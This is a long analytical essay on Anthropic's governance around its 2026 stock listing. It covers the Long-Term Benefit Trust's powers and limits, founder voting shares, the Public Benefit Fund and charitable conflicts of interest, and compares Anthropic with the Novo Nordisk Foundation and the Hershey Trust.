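Anthropic pays directors under a written arrangement. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists a document on director pay among the filing's 33 exhibits. The amounts have had less attention than the founders' votes, and KSL describes the committees that the trust's directors sit on but does not give the directors' pay or shareholdings. Listed companies normally pay outside directors partly in stock, on the theory that directors who own shares will look after other shareholders.

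A modest stock grant can become a large one at a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and Reuters reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion when the company filed. Ignoring dilution, a director's $500,000 of stock at the first valuation would be worth about $780,000 at the second. The director would have gained that $280,000 in a few months without having to do anything except avoid a disaster. A delay that lowered the share price by 2% would reduce the grant's value by about $16,000.

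How much that would influence a decision depends on the director. Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, is a billionaire, so $16,000 would mean nothing to him. Narasimhan's largest business interest is presumably Novartis, which might want better models for its research but might also worry about models that could help someone make a pathogen. Kreps's departure, which Loops presumes was due to a conflict of interest, suggests that outside interests do cause trouble on this board.

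A stronger objection is that even directors who own no stock must give stockholders' financial interests some weight, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. When the trust announced Narasimhan's appointment, it described its job as choosing directors who would balance Anthropic's commitment to stockholders with its mission. A director elected by the trust may therefore vote to release a model partly because a delay would cost stockholders tens of billions of dollars. A director of OpenAI Group who reasoned that way on a safety matter would violate the company's charter.

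The trustees' lack of stock affects who sits on the board much more than how the board decides. A trustee with no stock has no financial reason to choose or keep a director who would hurry, and the power to remove directors gives that independence some force. But Anthropic may release many models during a director's term, and the trustees do not, as trustees, take part in the board's discussion of each one. If they choose well, the resulting board could be better than a committee of people with no financial stake who know little about running a company. Anthropic quoted Shah praising Hastings's leadership experience, philanthropic work and commitment to addressing AI's challenges for society, so the trustees seem to weigh more than caution.

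The committee assignments are the best evidence that some of the trust's independence extends to the board. In October 2026, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust elected. No founder or investor sat on it. Sharma describes the committee's role as helping to oversee model safety and security, which is weaker than the power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release.

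Because the trust controls a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from some requirements, including having only independent directors on its nominating and corporate governance committee. Reuters found that Anthropic was using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The exemption is meant for companies whose controlling owner can protect its own interests. Anthropic's controlling owner is a trust meant to be independent of management, yet its control lets a manager take a seat that a listed company would normally have to give to an independent director.

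### The case that the trust is powerless

When Anthropic introduced the trust, it also disclosed that stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agreed. Morley and colleagues described this as a failsafe. The required supermajority was to rise over time as the trust gained power over more of the board.

A sensible reason for such a clause is that a bad group of trustees could stay forever if the trustees alone could approve changes to the trust. Five people who choose their own successors and answer to no electorate could make a terrible mistake or come to care about something other than the mission. Nobody had tried this arrangement at an AI company before.

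*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, noted that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published how large a majority they needed. If two or three big investors and the founders were enough, the trustees would know they were bound to lose a fight and have no reason to start one, so the override could keep them quiet without anyone using it. Outsiders could not tell whether the trustees approved of everything Anthropic did or had given up. The post concluded that Anthropic had given outsiders no good reason to believe the trustees could act against the stockholders' wishes.

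The post's complaint is about missing evidence, and the "maybe" in its title is important. A requirement of, for example, 90% of all votes would have made the override nearly useless, and the post had no evidence to rule this out. The terms stayed secret for more than three years. As late as October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Anthropic filed the trust agreement four days later.

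### Who can overrule the trustees now

Outside investors appear to have much less power over the trust than the post suggested. Loops read the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 and found no clause that would let stockholders override the trust. The charter did allow the Class T share to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. Loops concluded that any mechanism for getting rid of the trust had to be in the trust agreement.

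The stock market listing further reduced outside investors' power. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's other strategic partners mostly hold Class N stock, which has no votes except where the law requires them. Members of the public buy Class A stock, which carries votes, but the founders' company can outvote all Class A holders on most matters with its single Class F share. Anthropic warns in the filing that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of any stockholder vote.

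Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. This would help to explain another new class of stock, Class E, which Anthropic will issue to employees other than the founders. Class E has no economic rights and carries a vote only on "certain limited matters". Rijo reports that employees lose it if they go to work for a rival. It would be strange to create such a stock unless its few votes were on important matters, and changing the trust is an obvious candidate.

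On this reading, the trust is roughly "powerless" against a united company but not against Wall Street. That complicates the question of financial interest, because the trustees hold no stock but can act only if they don't provoke two groups who hold a lot of it. Class E stock pays employees nothing, but the employees who vote it presumably also own ordinary stock.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, employees had no vote on the decision, so they had to threaten to quit. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei and the staff were equally angry, the founders and employees could vote to override the trust without leaving their jobs. A vote would be easier to use than a threat to quit, and trustees would have to take that into account before they acted.

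Still, the need for both groups gives the trust some protection. If the founders wanted to release a model that many of its testers thought was unsafe, they could not rely on the employees' votes. The trust would be more secure when employees shared its worry than when it acted alone. The override could also serve safety, because trustees might someday be more eager to release a model than the people who built it.

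The balance will shift as founders leave. Class F disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. Reuters reports that Anthropic's stated aim is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and that if someone not bound by the mission came to hold the share, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

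### Who can take the trustees to court

Enforcing the trust means asking a court to make the trustees do what the agreement already requires, whereas overruling them changes what they may do. A stockholder who thought the trustees were neglecting the mission or the stockholders might want to try enforcing it.

According to Sharma, an outside investor, or a group acting together, can sue only after holding at least 10% of the votes in what the agreement calls "Non-Trust Voting Shares" continuously for at least a year. It must then stay above 10% until the lawsuit ends. The calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own.

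At Anthropic's size, few investors could meet this test. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion and two-thirds of that is voting stock, 10% of the voting stock costs $100 billion. Someone with $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance profit and mission. Enforcing the agreement that governs who Anthropic's directors are would take 50,000 times as much money. Anyone who first buys shares on the stock market must also wait a year before qualifying.

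The founders might qualify even without Class F. Lichtenberg puts their Class A holdings at about 240 million shares each, or 1.68 billion for all seven. Anthropic placed 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, in its Public Benefit Fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. Together the founders own about 10% of all the stock and a somewhat higher percentage of the voting stock. They don't need this route, because the agreement gives the holder of the Class F share its own right to enforce the trust. The company and the voting trustees have the same right.

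Anthropic can sue the trustees who are supposed to oversee it, but there is little protection against trustees who become too deferential to management. The company and the founders would have little reason to complain, and the trustees would be unlikely to sue themselves, though one dissenting trustee might. An outside investor with $100 billion of stock might object to lax oversight, but would more likely object to a delay that hurt the share price. No one with the right to sue represents the public. California's attorney general can take OpenAI to court over its safety promises under the 2025 memorandum, but no public official has a comparable agreement with the LTBT.

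The limits apply only to enforcing the trust agreement. As Sharma points out, stockholders keep their ordinary rights to sue Anthropic and its directors. The high threshold is also useful to trustees, because a trustee who backed an expensive delay would not have to worry that any unhappy shareholder could take the trust to court.

### When a release needs the trustees' approval

Most decisions about Anthropic's models never reach the trust. Before each release, the company's Frontier Red Team examines how the model could help a cyberattacker. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to delay the release, restrict access or keep the model from general use. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, staff prepare a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether the risk assessment and the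 resulting plans are adequate.

The one exception, Sharma explains, is that both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' AI systems already create the risk and its own model adds relatively little.

Suppose Anthropic has a model that could help a moderately skilled hacker attack a power grid. If its staff conclude that their safeguards will stop nearly all such attempts, the two executives can approve the release. Now suppose the safeguards are only moderately effective, but a competitor released a model with the same ability two months ago and hackers are already using it. The case for release then rests mainly on the competitor's model, and the executives need the trustees to agree.

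Trustees who own no stock are well placed to judge the argument that a developer should release a model because someone else will do it anyway. That argument is most attractive to a company that is losing customers to a competitor. Every developer can also make it about the others, so all of them can end up releasing models that none would have released alone. A trustee with nothing to gain from the release should find it easier to point this out. OpenAI's committee has wider power over releases, but its members are directors of a charity that would become poorer if they used it.

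The requirement depends on a judgment about when a case relies "heavily" on other companies' risks. The people who write the Risk Report have a good deal of control over how heavily it does. They could put more weight on the safeguards and mention competitors only in passing, and might sincerely believe this emphasis was right. Sharma asks who ensures that Anthropic obtains the approvals before proceeding, and how it would settle a disagreement among the managers, the board and the trust.

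The trustees have other ways to affect a release. Kahn reports that they advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks and its effects on society. The charter in force before the listing also required Anthropic to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Loops presumes this was meant to let the trust act through its directors before it was too late. Replacing directors would be a slow and very public way to stop one launch, so advice probably has more influence from week to week.

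Kahn, loops and Reuters all examined the trust's powers in October 2026, and none mentions a release that the trust delayed, changed or refused to approve. This is only weak evidence that the trustees have been passive. The two delays OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested came to light only because Zico Kolter had to testify about them, and Anthropic has had no such trial. The trustees may have talked Anthropic out of something in private. They may also never have faced a Risk Report that needed their approval, in which case nobody yet knows how trustees with no stock would handle one.

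## Anthropic's founders and its Public Benefit Fund

The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board hold no stock, but the seven founders who control most other stockholder votes own about 1.69 billion shares. The company has put about 847 million nonvoting shares into a new Public Benefit Fund.

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and they closed at $88.91 on November 20, their second day of trading (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). At that price, the founders' shares were worth about $150 billion and the Public Benefit Fund's about $75 billion. The whole company, with roughly 18 billion shares, was worth about $1.6 trillion.

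### One share and seven founders

Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, the ordinary kind that the public can buy. The founders also control the single Class F share through a limited liability company. This share carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally. It has no claim on profits, and issuing new shares cannot dilute its voting power.

A majority of the seven decides how to vote the Class F share, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of a Reuters report. Lichtenberg explains that if they cannot form a majority, the share's votes follow the split among public Class A holders.

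Founders can give away nearly all their stock and keep this power. They stay in the LLC as long as they keep 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing, as Sataua reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026).

| | Before any gifts | After giving 80% | After giving 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One founder's shares | 240 million | 48 million | 4.8 million |
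| Value at $88.91 | $21.3 billion | $4.3 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Founder's own loss if the price falls 2% | $427 million | $85 million | $9 million |
| All seven founders' part of the general vote | about 57% | about 51.5% | about 50.2% |

The last row is a rough estimate, which assumes that two-thirds of Anthropic's shares are Class A and that whoever receives the founders' gifts votes independently of the founders.

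The 2% rule also means that founders must have a personal stake in Anthropic, worth more than $400 million at the November price, to help vote the Class F share, whereas trustees must not have one. Because the LLC can remove a founder who quits, a founder who resigned in protest over a dangerous release could also lose their say in that vote.

Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the founders can name their successors in a confidential, ranked list. Outsiders therefore cannot check what financial interests a future member would bring. (Mann helped start the company but is not in the LLC.)

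Class F gives the founders no direct vote on releasing a model, but it lets them fill three of the board's seven seats. Before the listing, investors with preferred stock chose one of those three directors. The trust elects the other four, but one of them also needs the consent of the board's nominating committee. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that the founders will probably control that committee. If the founders and the trust disagreed about a release, a director whom both had accepted could cast the deciding vote.

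The founders probably have more influence over releases through their jobs than through Class F. As chief executive, Dario Amodei is one of the two people with the final say on Anthropic's risk assessments.

### What the 80% pledge changes

Each founder has pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic stock to charity. In its filing, Anthropic calls the pledges voluntary and revocable, and leaves open when the founders will give and to whom.

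A 1% rise in the share price adds about $213 million to the value of a founder's holding. That is about 12 times Dario Amodei's total 2025 pay of just under $18 million. If he honors the pledge, he keeps about $43 million of the gain and $171 million goes to charity.

The pledge would remove four-fifths of a founder's motive to raise the share price if the founder cared only about private wealth and was certain to keep it. A founder who wants the charities to have the money would still have the whole motive.

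The second case seems closer to the truth. Many of Anthropic's founders and employees are close to effective altruism, a movement whose preferred causes include global health and AI safety, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Someone who already has $4 billion can do little with another $17 billion except give it away, but a donor who wants to pay for vaccines or safety research can always use more. The pledge may therefore cover the money that mattered least to the founders personally, while giving them a respectable reason to care how large their fortune is.

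Still, a donor who wants to help strangers should also care about the strangers a dangerous model could hurt, and so should be more careful than an ordinary stockholder when the danger is clear. This concern is less reassuring when the evidence is ambiguous, because the good the money could do can tempt the donor to read the evidence favorably.

In a January essay that Sataua quotes, Amodei worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". This is his stated reason for the pledge, and it has little to do with release decisions. Giving the money away addresses that concern whether or not the prospect of giving it away affects how Anthropic makes it.

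Selling early would do more to reduce the founders' financial interest. Once a founder has sold shares and donated the cash, neither the founder nor the charity loses anything on those shares if the price falls. But 80% of the founders' stock is about 1.35 billion shares, more than the 1.13 billion in the whole public offering, so they could not sell it all quickly without pushing down the price. Existing stockholders sold only 24 million shares in total in the offering.

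### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced the Fund in October 2026 with 5% of the company's shares. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. New shares from the listing have since diluted the original 5% to about 4.6%.

Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the Fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The Fund is an LLC that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic's managers and board control it unless they have legally given up that power. They could ask outsiders to choose the grants, but could presumably also replace those outsiders.

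Anthropic says the Fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Its main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic has ruled out using the Fund's stock for lobbying or political giving.

Anthropic set up the Fund as an LLC rather than a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. The 5% annual spending rule for private foundations does not cover an LLC, so that rule will not force the Fund to sell shares. The Fund holds Class N shares, which generally become voting Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them.

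The announced terms leave room for grants to AI safety groups. Anthropic plans to keep its own safety research inside the company, reasoning that the work also has commercial value, but that plan does not determine what the Fund may give to outside groups. The ban on political giving would not stop the Fund from paying a nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models. Such a grant would come from a subsidiary of the company being tested, so it should count as a payment from the developer. The Fund could avoid this conflict of interest by excluding evaluators and spending its $75 billion on other causes.

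The formula for adding shares slightly resembles the OpenAI Foundation's warrant, because the Fund's percentage can grow with the company's value. With a hypothetical baseline of $1 trillion, the Fund's 5% would be worth just under $75 billion just before Anthropic reached $1.5 trillion. At $1.5 trillion, the board could raise the holding to 7%, worth $105 billion. An executive who wanted the Fund to have the extra $30 billion would have a reason to help the company reach that value, though a weaker one than under a contract, since the board can decline to add the shares.

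The charity that has to decide whether to delay an OpenAI model also loses money when OpenAI's share price falls. Anthropic's Fund belongs to the company and does not decide on releases, so its stake cannot bias an overseer, but it also cannot stop a bad launch. The Fund could influence a release only through executives and directors who look forward to giving its money away, and the founders among them have a much larger interest in their own shares.

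### Charities whose shares Dario Amodei votes

Some charitable stockholders have a financial interest in Anthropic but no say in how their shares are voted. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies, which let one person vote another's shares, among the exhibits to the filing. The proxies give Amodei the votes of two charity funds to which other people donate stock, according to *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says* (Dina, 2026).

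If an employee gives shares to one of these funds, the fund gets the money from them, but Amodei votes them. This rarely matters while Class F exists, because the founders already have a majority when they agree. It could matter after Class F ended, or if the founders were deadlocked, since Class A holders would then decide the outcome. A charity that thought Anthropic was being reckless could complain publicly or sell its shares, but could not vote them against management.

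### Nonprofits that expect gifts

Anthropic says the Fund and earlier pledges together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit. At the November price, those shares are worth about $300 billion, more than the OpenAI Foundation's stake. The Fund and the founders' pledges account for about 13 of the 20 percentage points. Employee gifts and Anthropic's matching contributions presumably make up most of the rest.

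KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that nonprofits are already preparing to expand. A nonprofit that expects such gifts has an indirect interest in Anthropic's share price even before it receives anything. That interest grows if the nonprofit hires in advance, because it will then need the money to pay its new staff.

AI safety groups deserve particular attention because effective altruists favor their work and some of these groups may evaluate Anthropic's models. In a hypothetical case, a group that tests models expects $50 million from Anthropic employees over five years. If it publishes a finding that lowers the share price by 2%, the expected gifts lose $1 million in value. If the finding offends the donors and they support someone else, the group loses all $50 million, a risk its director can see without anyone making a threat.

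Donors may also push a safety group to be more critical. Some employees will give because they want someone outside the company to criticize it, and they might stop giving if the group's reports became too friendly. A group with hundreds of small donors also has less to fear from losing one of them than a group that relies on a single founder.

Ordinary charity filings would reveal little of this. US public charities report their large donors to the IRS but can generally withhold the names from the public. Many wealthy people also give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that makes grants on the donor's recommendation. The recipient's records may then name that charity instead of the donor.

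A safety group could disclose how much of its income comes from a developer, its founders and its staff, including money given through donor-advised funds. It could also publish how many of the developer's shares it owns, when it plans to sell them, and whether its directors or staff own any. Gifts the group hopes to receive are harder to document because there may be no written promise. But a group that is hiring in expectation of them must have put a figure in its budget, which it could publish.

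### What the listing changed

Public trading gives charities a simple way to end their exposure. A charity with shares in a private company may have to wait for a buyer or for the company's permission to sell. Once any temporary restrictions expire, a charity given Anthropic stock can sell it on the day it arrives and put the money in government bonds. If it keeps the stock after that, it is choosing to depend on Anthropic's share price.

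The founders' giving will also be easier to check. US securities rules require directors and senior officers of listed companies to report gifts of their company's stock within two business days. Dario and Daniela Amodei are both directors and senior officers, so these reports should show when they start fulfilling their pledges. The reports may not show which charity eventually spends the money.

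One drawback of the listing is that everyone can now see within minutes how investors react to a delayed model. At the November price, a 2% fall would reduce the value of the founders' combined holdings by about $3 billion. The founders could have estimated such a loss before the listing, but it is harder to ignore when the price is public, especially with thousands of employees watching it too.

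Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing, and Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 30. It could therefore probably afford to hold back a model for some months. But its commitments over a longer period total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and it will need enormous sales to pay for them. Google can also tie some of its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contract, and a long delay might cause the company to miss one.

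Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners, all suppliers, paid about $26 billion for Class N shares alongside the public. Their influence comes from contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner points out that having these rights is not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

### When public benefit becomes costly

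Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley and one of two scholars quoted in Ortutay's report for the Associated Press, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to its mission only up to a point. The trustees cannot make the directors' everyday decisions. If they disagree with the directors, they have to go to the trouble of removing them, and Gadinis notes they "may not be able to remove a majority". The nominating committee has a say over one of the trust's four seats, which supports his point.

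Gadinis sees more value in the public benefit charter when someone tries to buy the company. When Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than its advisers thought it was worth, the directors' duties to stockholders obliged them to sell, even if they distrusted Musk. A public benefit corporation's directors could have considered more than stockholders' interests. At Anthropic, the founders' majority and the trust's seats would also make a hostile takeover very difficult. These protections do little to stop the people already in charge from releasing a model too soon.

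Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She wonders whether competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, will lead Anthropic and OpenAI to loosen their safeguards. She also worries that people in Silicon Valley are so convinced they are helping humanity that they may not ask the right questions about what public benefit means. Founders could make this mistake even if they gave away all their shares.

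Anthropic has already given up some revenue. It restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and says it has not developed image and video generators because it wants to use its computing power for research and safety. The Mythos decision is better evidence that Anthropic is willing to give up revenue, because not building the generators also saved money. But Anthropic made both choices before its shares had a public price.

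The filing warns investors that the company may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. Class A holders have little power either to prevent such decisions or to demand that the company forgo a risky release if the founders decide the money is worth the risk.

Gadinis expects that public scrutiny may restrain Anthropic as much as its formal structure does, because investors will ask questions and the company will want their trust. This should lead Anthropic to disclose more about safety, but it may not make the company more cautious, since many of those investors will want the next model soon.

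## Foundations that control companies outside AI: Novo Nordisk and Hershey

Charities controlled large companies long before OpenAI existed. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug company that makes Ozempic and Wegovy, and a trust that funds a Pennsylvania boarding school controls the Hershey chocolate company. Each has most of the votes in its company but only around 30% of the shares, and keeps much of its wealth in that stock. The OpenAI Foundation, with its 26% stake, is in roughly the same position.

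### A foundation that cannot sell

The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds its Novo Nordisk stock through an investment company, Novo Holdings, which has 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes, according to its *Annual Results 2025*. Its share of the votes is larger because it owns all the A shares, which carry ten votes each, while the publicly traded B shares carry one.

The first purpose listed in the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association* is to provide "a stable basis for the commercial and research activities" of Novo Nordisk and Novonesis, a maker of enzymes and microbes that the foundation also controls. The later purposes are to support medical research, diabetes research at Danish hospitals, and other scientific, humanitarian and social causes. A director who wants Novo Nordisk to sell more drugs is therefore pursuing one of the foundation's own purposes, whereas commercial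 success at OpenAI is at most a means to the nonprofit's mission.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles forbid any sale of the A shares. The directors may give up control only as part of a transaction such as a merger or a new share issue, and only if they think the companies need it to stay competitive. They also need a two-thirds vote and the consent of the Danish foundation authority. The directors choose their own successors and receive an annual fee, which must be reasonable given the finances of the Foundation and its companies.

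A foundation that cannot sell its controlling shares relies heavily on dividends. Novo Holdings (2026) reported total income and investment returns of €2.8 billion for 2025, of which €2.0 billion was dividends from the two companies. OpenAI was still losing money that year and could not afford to pay dividends, so its Foundation has to sell shares to get money out of them. This gives it a more direct reason to care about the share price.

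### The board dispute of October 2025

Novo Nordisk's weight-loss drugs briefly made it the most valuable company in Europe, but its American rival Eli Lilly overtook it in that market. In *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*, Hipwell and Parker (2025) reported that Novo's shares had fallen 56% in 12 months. The company had already replaced its chief executive with Maziar Mike Doustdar, who planned to cut 11% of the workforce.

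The board and the Foundation agreed that the board needed new members, but not on how many or how soon. According to Novo Nordisk (2025), the board wanted to add a few people with particular skills and otherwise preserve continuity, while the Foundation wanted more extensive change. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) also wanted to act at once instead of waiting for the annual meeting in March. Its chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016, told analysts that the board had been too slow to recognize how the US market was changing, and on a call with reporters he described "a huge failure".

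Chair Helge Lund, the vice chair and five independent directors agreed to leave because they knew they would be outvoted. Only the head of Novo Holdings and four employee representatives remained. Shareholders elected Sørensen as chair on November 14 (Novo Nordisk, 2025).

This departed from the Foundation's usual practice. Novo Holdings' *The Novo Group* describes an arm's-length relationship in which the holding company nominates two directors to each company's board and leaves the companies to run themselves. BioSpace reported that Sørensen planned to stay for two or three years and told investors that the Foundation did not want this kind of governance in the future. In the meantime, he chairs both the Foundation and the company, as Bret Taylor does at OpenAI.

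Novo Nordisk's workforce has since shrunk from about 78,400 to 69,505, in line with the planned cut. BioSpace reported in March 2026 that the company's market value had fallen in February to its lowest since before Wegovy's approval in June 2021. But a few months is too short to judge a new board at a company whose drugs take years to develop.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation had money at stake in the dispute. Novo Holdings' total assets fell from €142 billion to €93 billion during 2025, mostly because of Novo Nordisk's share price, and the Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* acknowledges that the investment company's results influence how much the charity gives away. But the articles also make the company's stability one of the Foundation's purposes, so a foundation with the same votes and no money at stake might have done the same thing.

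The dispute is better evidence about a foundation's power over a company. The Foundation replaced seven of the company's 12 directors in under four weeks, without the staff revolt and investor pressure that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. One investor told Hipwell and Parker that it felt like a "clean sweep", and the shares fell 2.4% on the day of the announcement. But investors who had lost more than half their money presumably wanted the company to change course too. A foundation that replaced a board to slow a company down could not count on investors to go along with it.

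### Hershey's trustees try to diversify

Milton Hershey and his wife founded a school for orphan boys in 1909, and in 1918 he gave its trust nearly everything he owned, including company stock then worth $60 million. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) reports that by 2002 the Milton Hershey School Trust had 32% of the Hershey Company's shares and 77% of the votes. The stock made up 57% of the trust's $5.8 billion in assets.

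For decades, the Trust's dependence on dividends made the company's managers cautious. After the Second World War, Hershey's successor worried so much about swings in the price of cocoa that he rationed the company's products and built silos to stockpile beans instead of building factories to meet booming demand. This supports the argument that a charity with most of its wealth in one company will want that company to avoid risk, although the risk that concerned these managers was to the dividends.

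The trustees began to worry about the concentration after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom. If ten unrelated companies are equally risky and offer the same average return, an investor who spreads money evenly across all ten can expect that return with a tenth of the variance. The Trust was taking extra risk without a higher expected return. In December 2001, the office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, reportedly urged the trustees to diversify.

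On July 25, 2002, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Hershey Trust's trustees planned to diversify its holdings by selling control of the Hershey company. Residents, workers and former executives protested that a buyer would close local plants. Pennsylvania Attorney General Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale. His office conceded that the Trust's investments were imprudently concentrated in Hershey stock, but it argued that the public was the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust and that a sale would hurt the surrounding community. The trustees answered that the trust deed devoted the income exclusively to the Milton Hershey School.

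On September 4, a judge blocked any sale while the case continued. Ten days later, the chewing gum company Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. The trustees met for ten hours on September 17. Their chair had received death threats and had an armed guard at home. Just before midnight, the trustees voted 10 to 7 to reject all the bids.

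All seven trustees who had voted to continue with the sale lost their seats, along with three others, and four people from central Pennsylvania joined the board. The state also changed its law so that trustees must prove by clear and convincing evidence that a sale is necessary if the attorney general objects to a charitable trust selling control of a listed company that its founder gave it. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* calls the attorney general's and courts' handling of the case "outrageous", but accepts that a trustee could reasonably have supported or opposed the sale.

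### How much the failed sale cost

Klick and Sitkoff measured investors' reactions with an event study, which separates the effect of a piece of news from ordinary market movements. They used the 100 trading days before the announcement to estimate how Hershey's share price normally moved with the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. That gave them an expected return for each later day, and they treated the difference as the effect of the news:

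**Abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)**

The constants *a* and *b* come from the earlier 100 days. The formula predicted a fall of 0.2% on July 25, but the shares rose 25.3%, so the abnormal return was 25.5%.

| Date in 2002 | News | Closing price, day before and same day | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 25 | Newspaper reveals the planned sale | $62.50, $78.30 | +25.5% |
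| September 4 | Judge blocks a sale | $75.60, $72.51 | −4.7% |
| September 18 | Market learns that the trustees have given up | $73.81, $65.00 | −11.8% |

The last fall is smaller than the first rise, probably because investors had already begun to doubt that the sale would happen.

Three other food companies also had unusually high stock returns on July 25. Adjusting for them reduces Hershey's abnormal return to 22.6%, which is still very large. Klick and Sitkoff also compared the three dates with 600 randomly chosen days. The first and last dates still stood out clearly, but the reaction to the judge's order was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard.

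They estimate that blocking the sale cost shareholders $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the Trust. This looks somewhat too high, because they took 25.5% of the company's value at the close on July 25, after the shares had already risen. The same percentage of the previous day's value is about $2.2 billion, including about $700 million for the Trust.

Klick and Sitkoff conclude that the trustees had been passing up money, since their 77% of the votes already allowed them to make the company change its strategy. A buyer might instead have overpaid in order to run a bigger company, but Klick and Sitkoff reply that good trustees would have taken that money for the school too. Because they studied only one trust, they don't generalize about the size of the loss.

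A sale that benefited shareholders could also have hurt workers. The judge expected a buyer to recover some of its costs by cutting jobs. By Klick and Sitkoff's figures, stopping the sale would have had to be worth about $199,000 to each of Hershey's 13,700 workers to offset the shareholders' loss (or about $160,000 on the lower estimate). Control stayed in Pennsylvania, but in 2007 the company announced 1,500 layoffs and a new factory in Mexico.

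### Selling shares and keeping control

Trust law gave Hershey's trustees a strong reason to sell. Klick and Sitkoff write that the law has come to treat a failure to diversify as close to a breach of duty in itself. The town's jobs and the wish to keep control were reasons not to sell, and they prevailed even though the trust deed listed neither as a purpose.

The conflict was sharp partly because the trustees tried to diversify by selling control of the company. They had rejected milder options, such as having the company buy back some of the Trust's shares, which would have raised less money.

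Novo Holdings has diversified more gradually. It must keep its A shares in Novo Nordisk, but the articles allow it to sell B shares. It has also built a separate investment portfolio, which grew from €29 billion to €30 billion in 2025 while Novo Nordisk's shares fell sharply. That portfolio is only about a third of its assets, so the Foundation remains heavily exposed to one drug company. The OpenAI Foundation does not face Hershey's choice, because its Class N stock would keep it in control.

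### Research on foundation-owned companies

Hershey and Novo Nordisk are not typical, since both drew attention through a public fight. Foundation ownership is common in northern Europe, which allows broader comparisons. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) used Danish data to compare foundation-owned companies with others. The foundation-owned companies had more stable ownership, replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index the researchers built to measure how long-term a company's approach to finance, investment and employment was.

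Economists had expected such companies to perform poorly, because a foundation's directors choose their own successors and answer to no owner. But earlier studies found that, on average, they were about as profitable as other companies or slightly more so. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a comparison across 28 countries in which foundation-owned firms remained financially competitive and scored about 8 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings.

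These comparisons do not establish that foundation ownership makes a company more patient. Founders decide which companies foundations receive, and few would leave a struggling business to a charity that depends on its dividends. A profitable company with little debt would probably survive longer under any owner. A founder who disliked borrowing might also be more likely to set up a foundation. Klick and Sitkoff avoid this problem by comparing Hershey with itself over a few weeks, but their study covers only one company.

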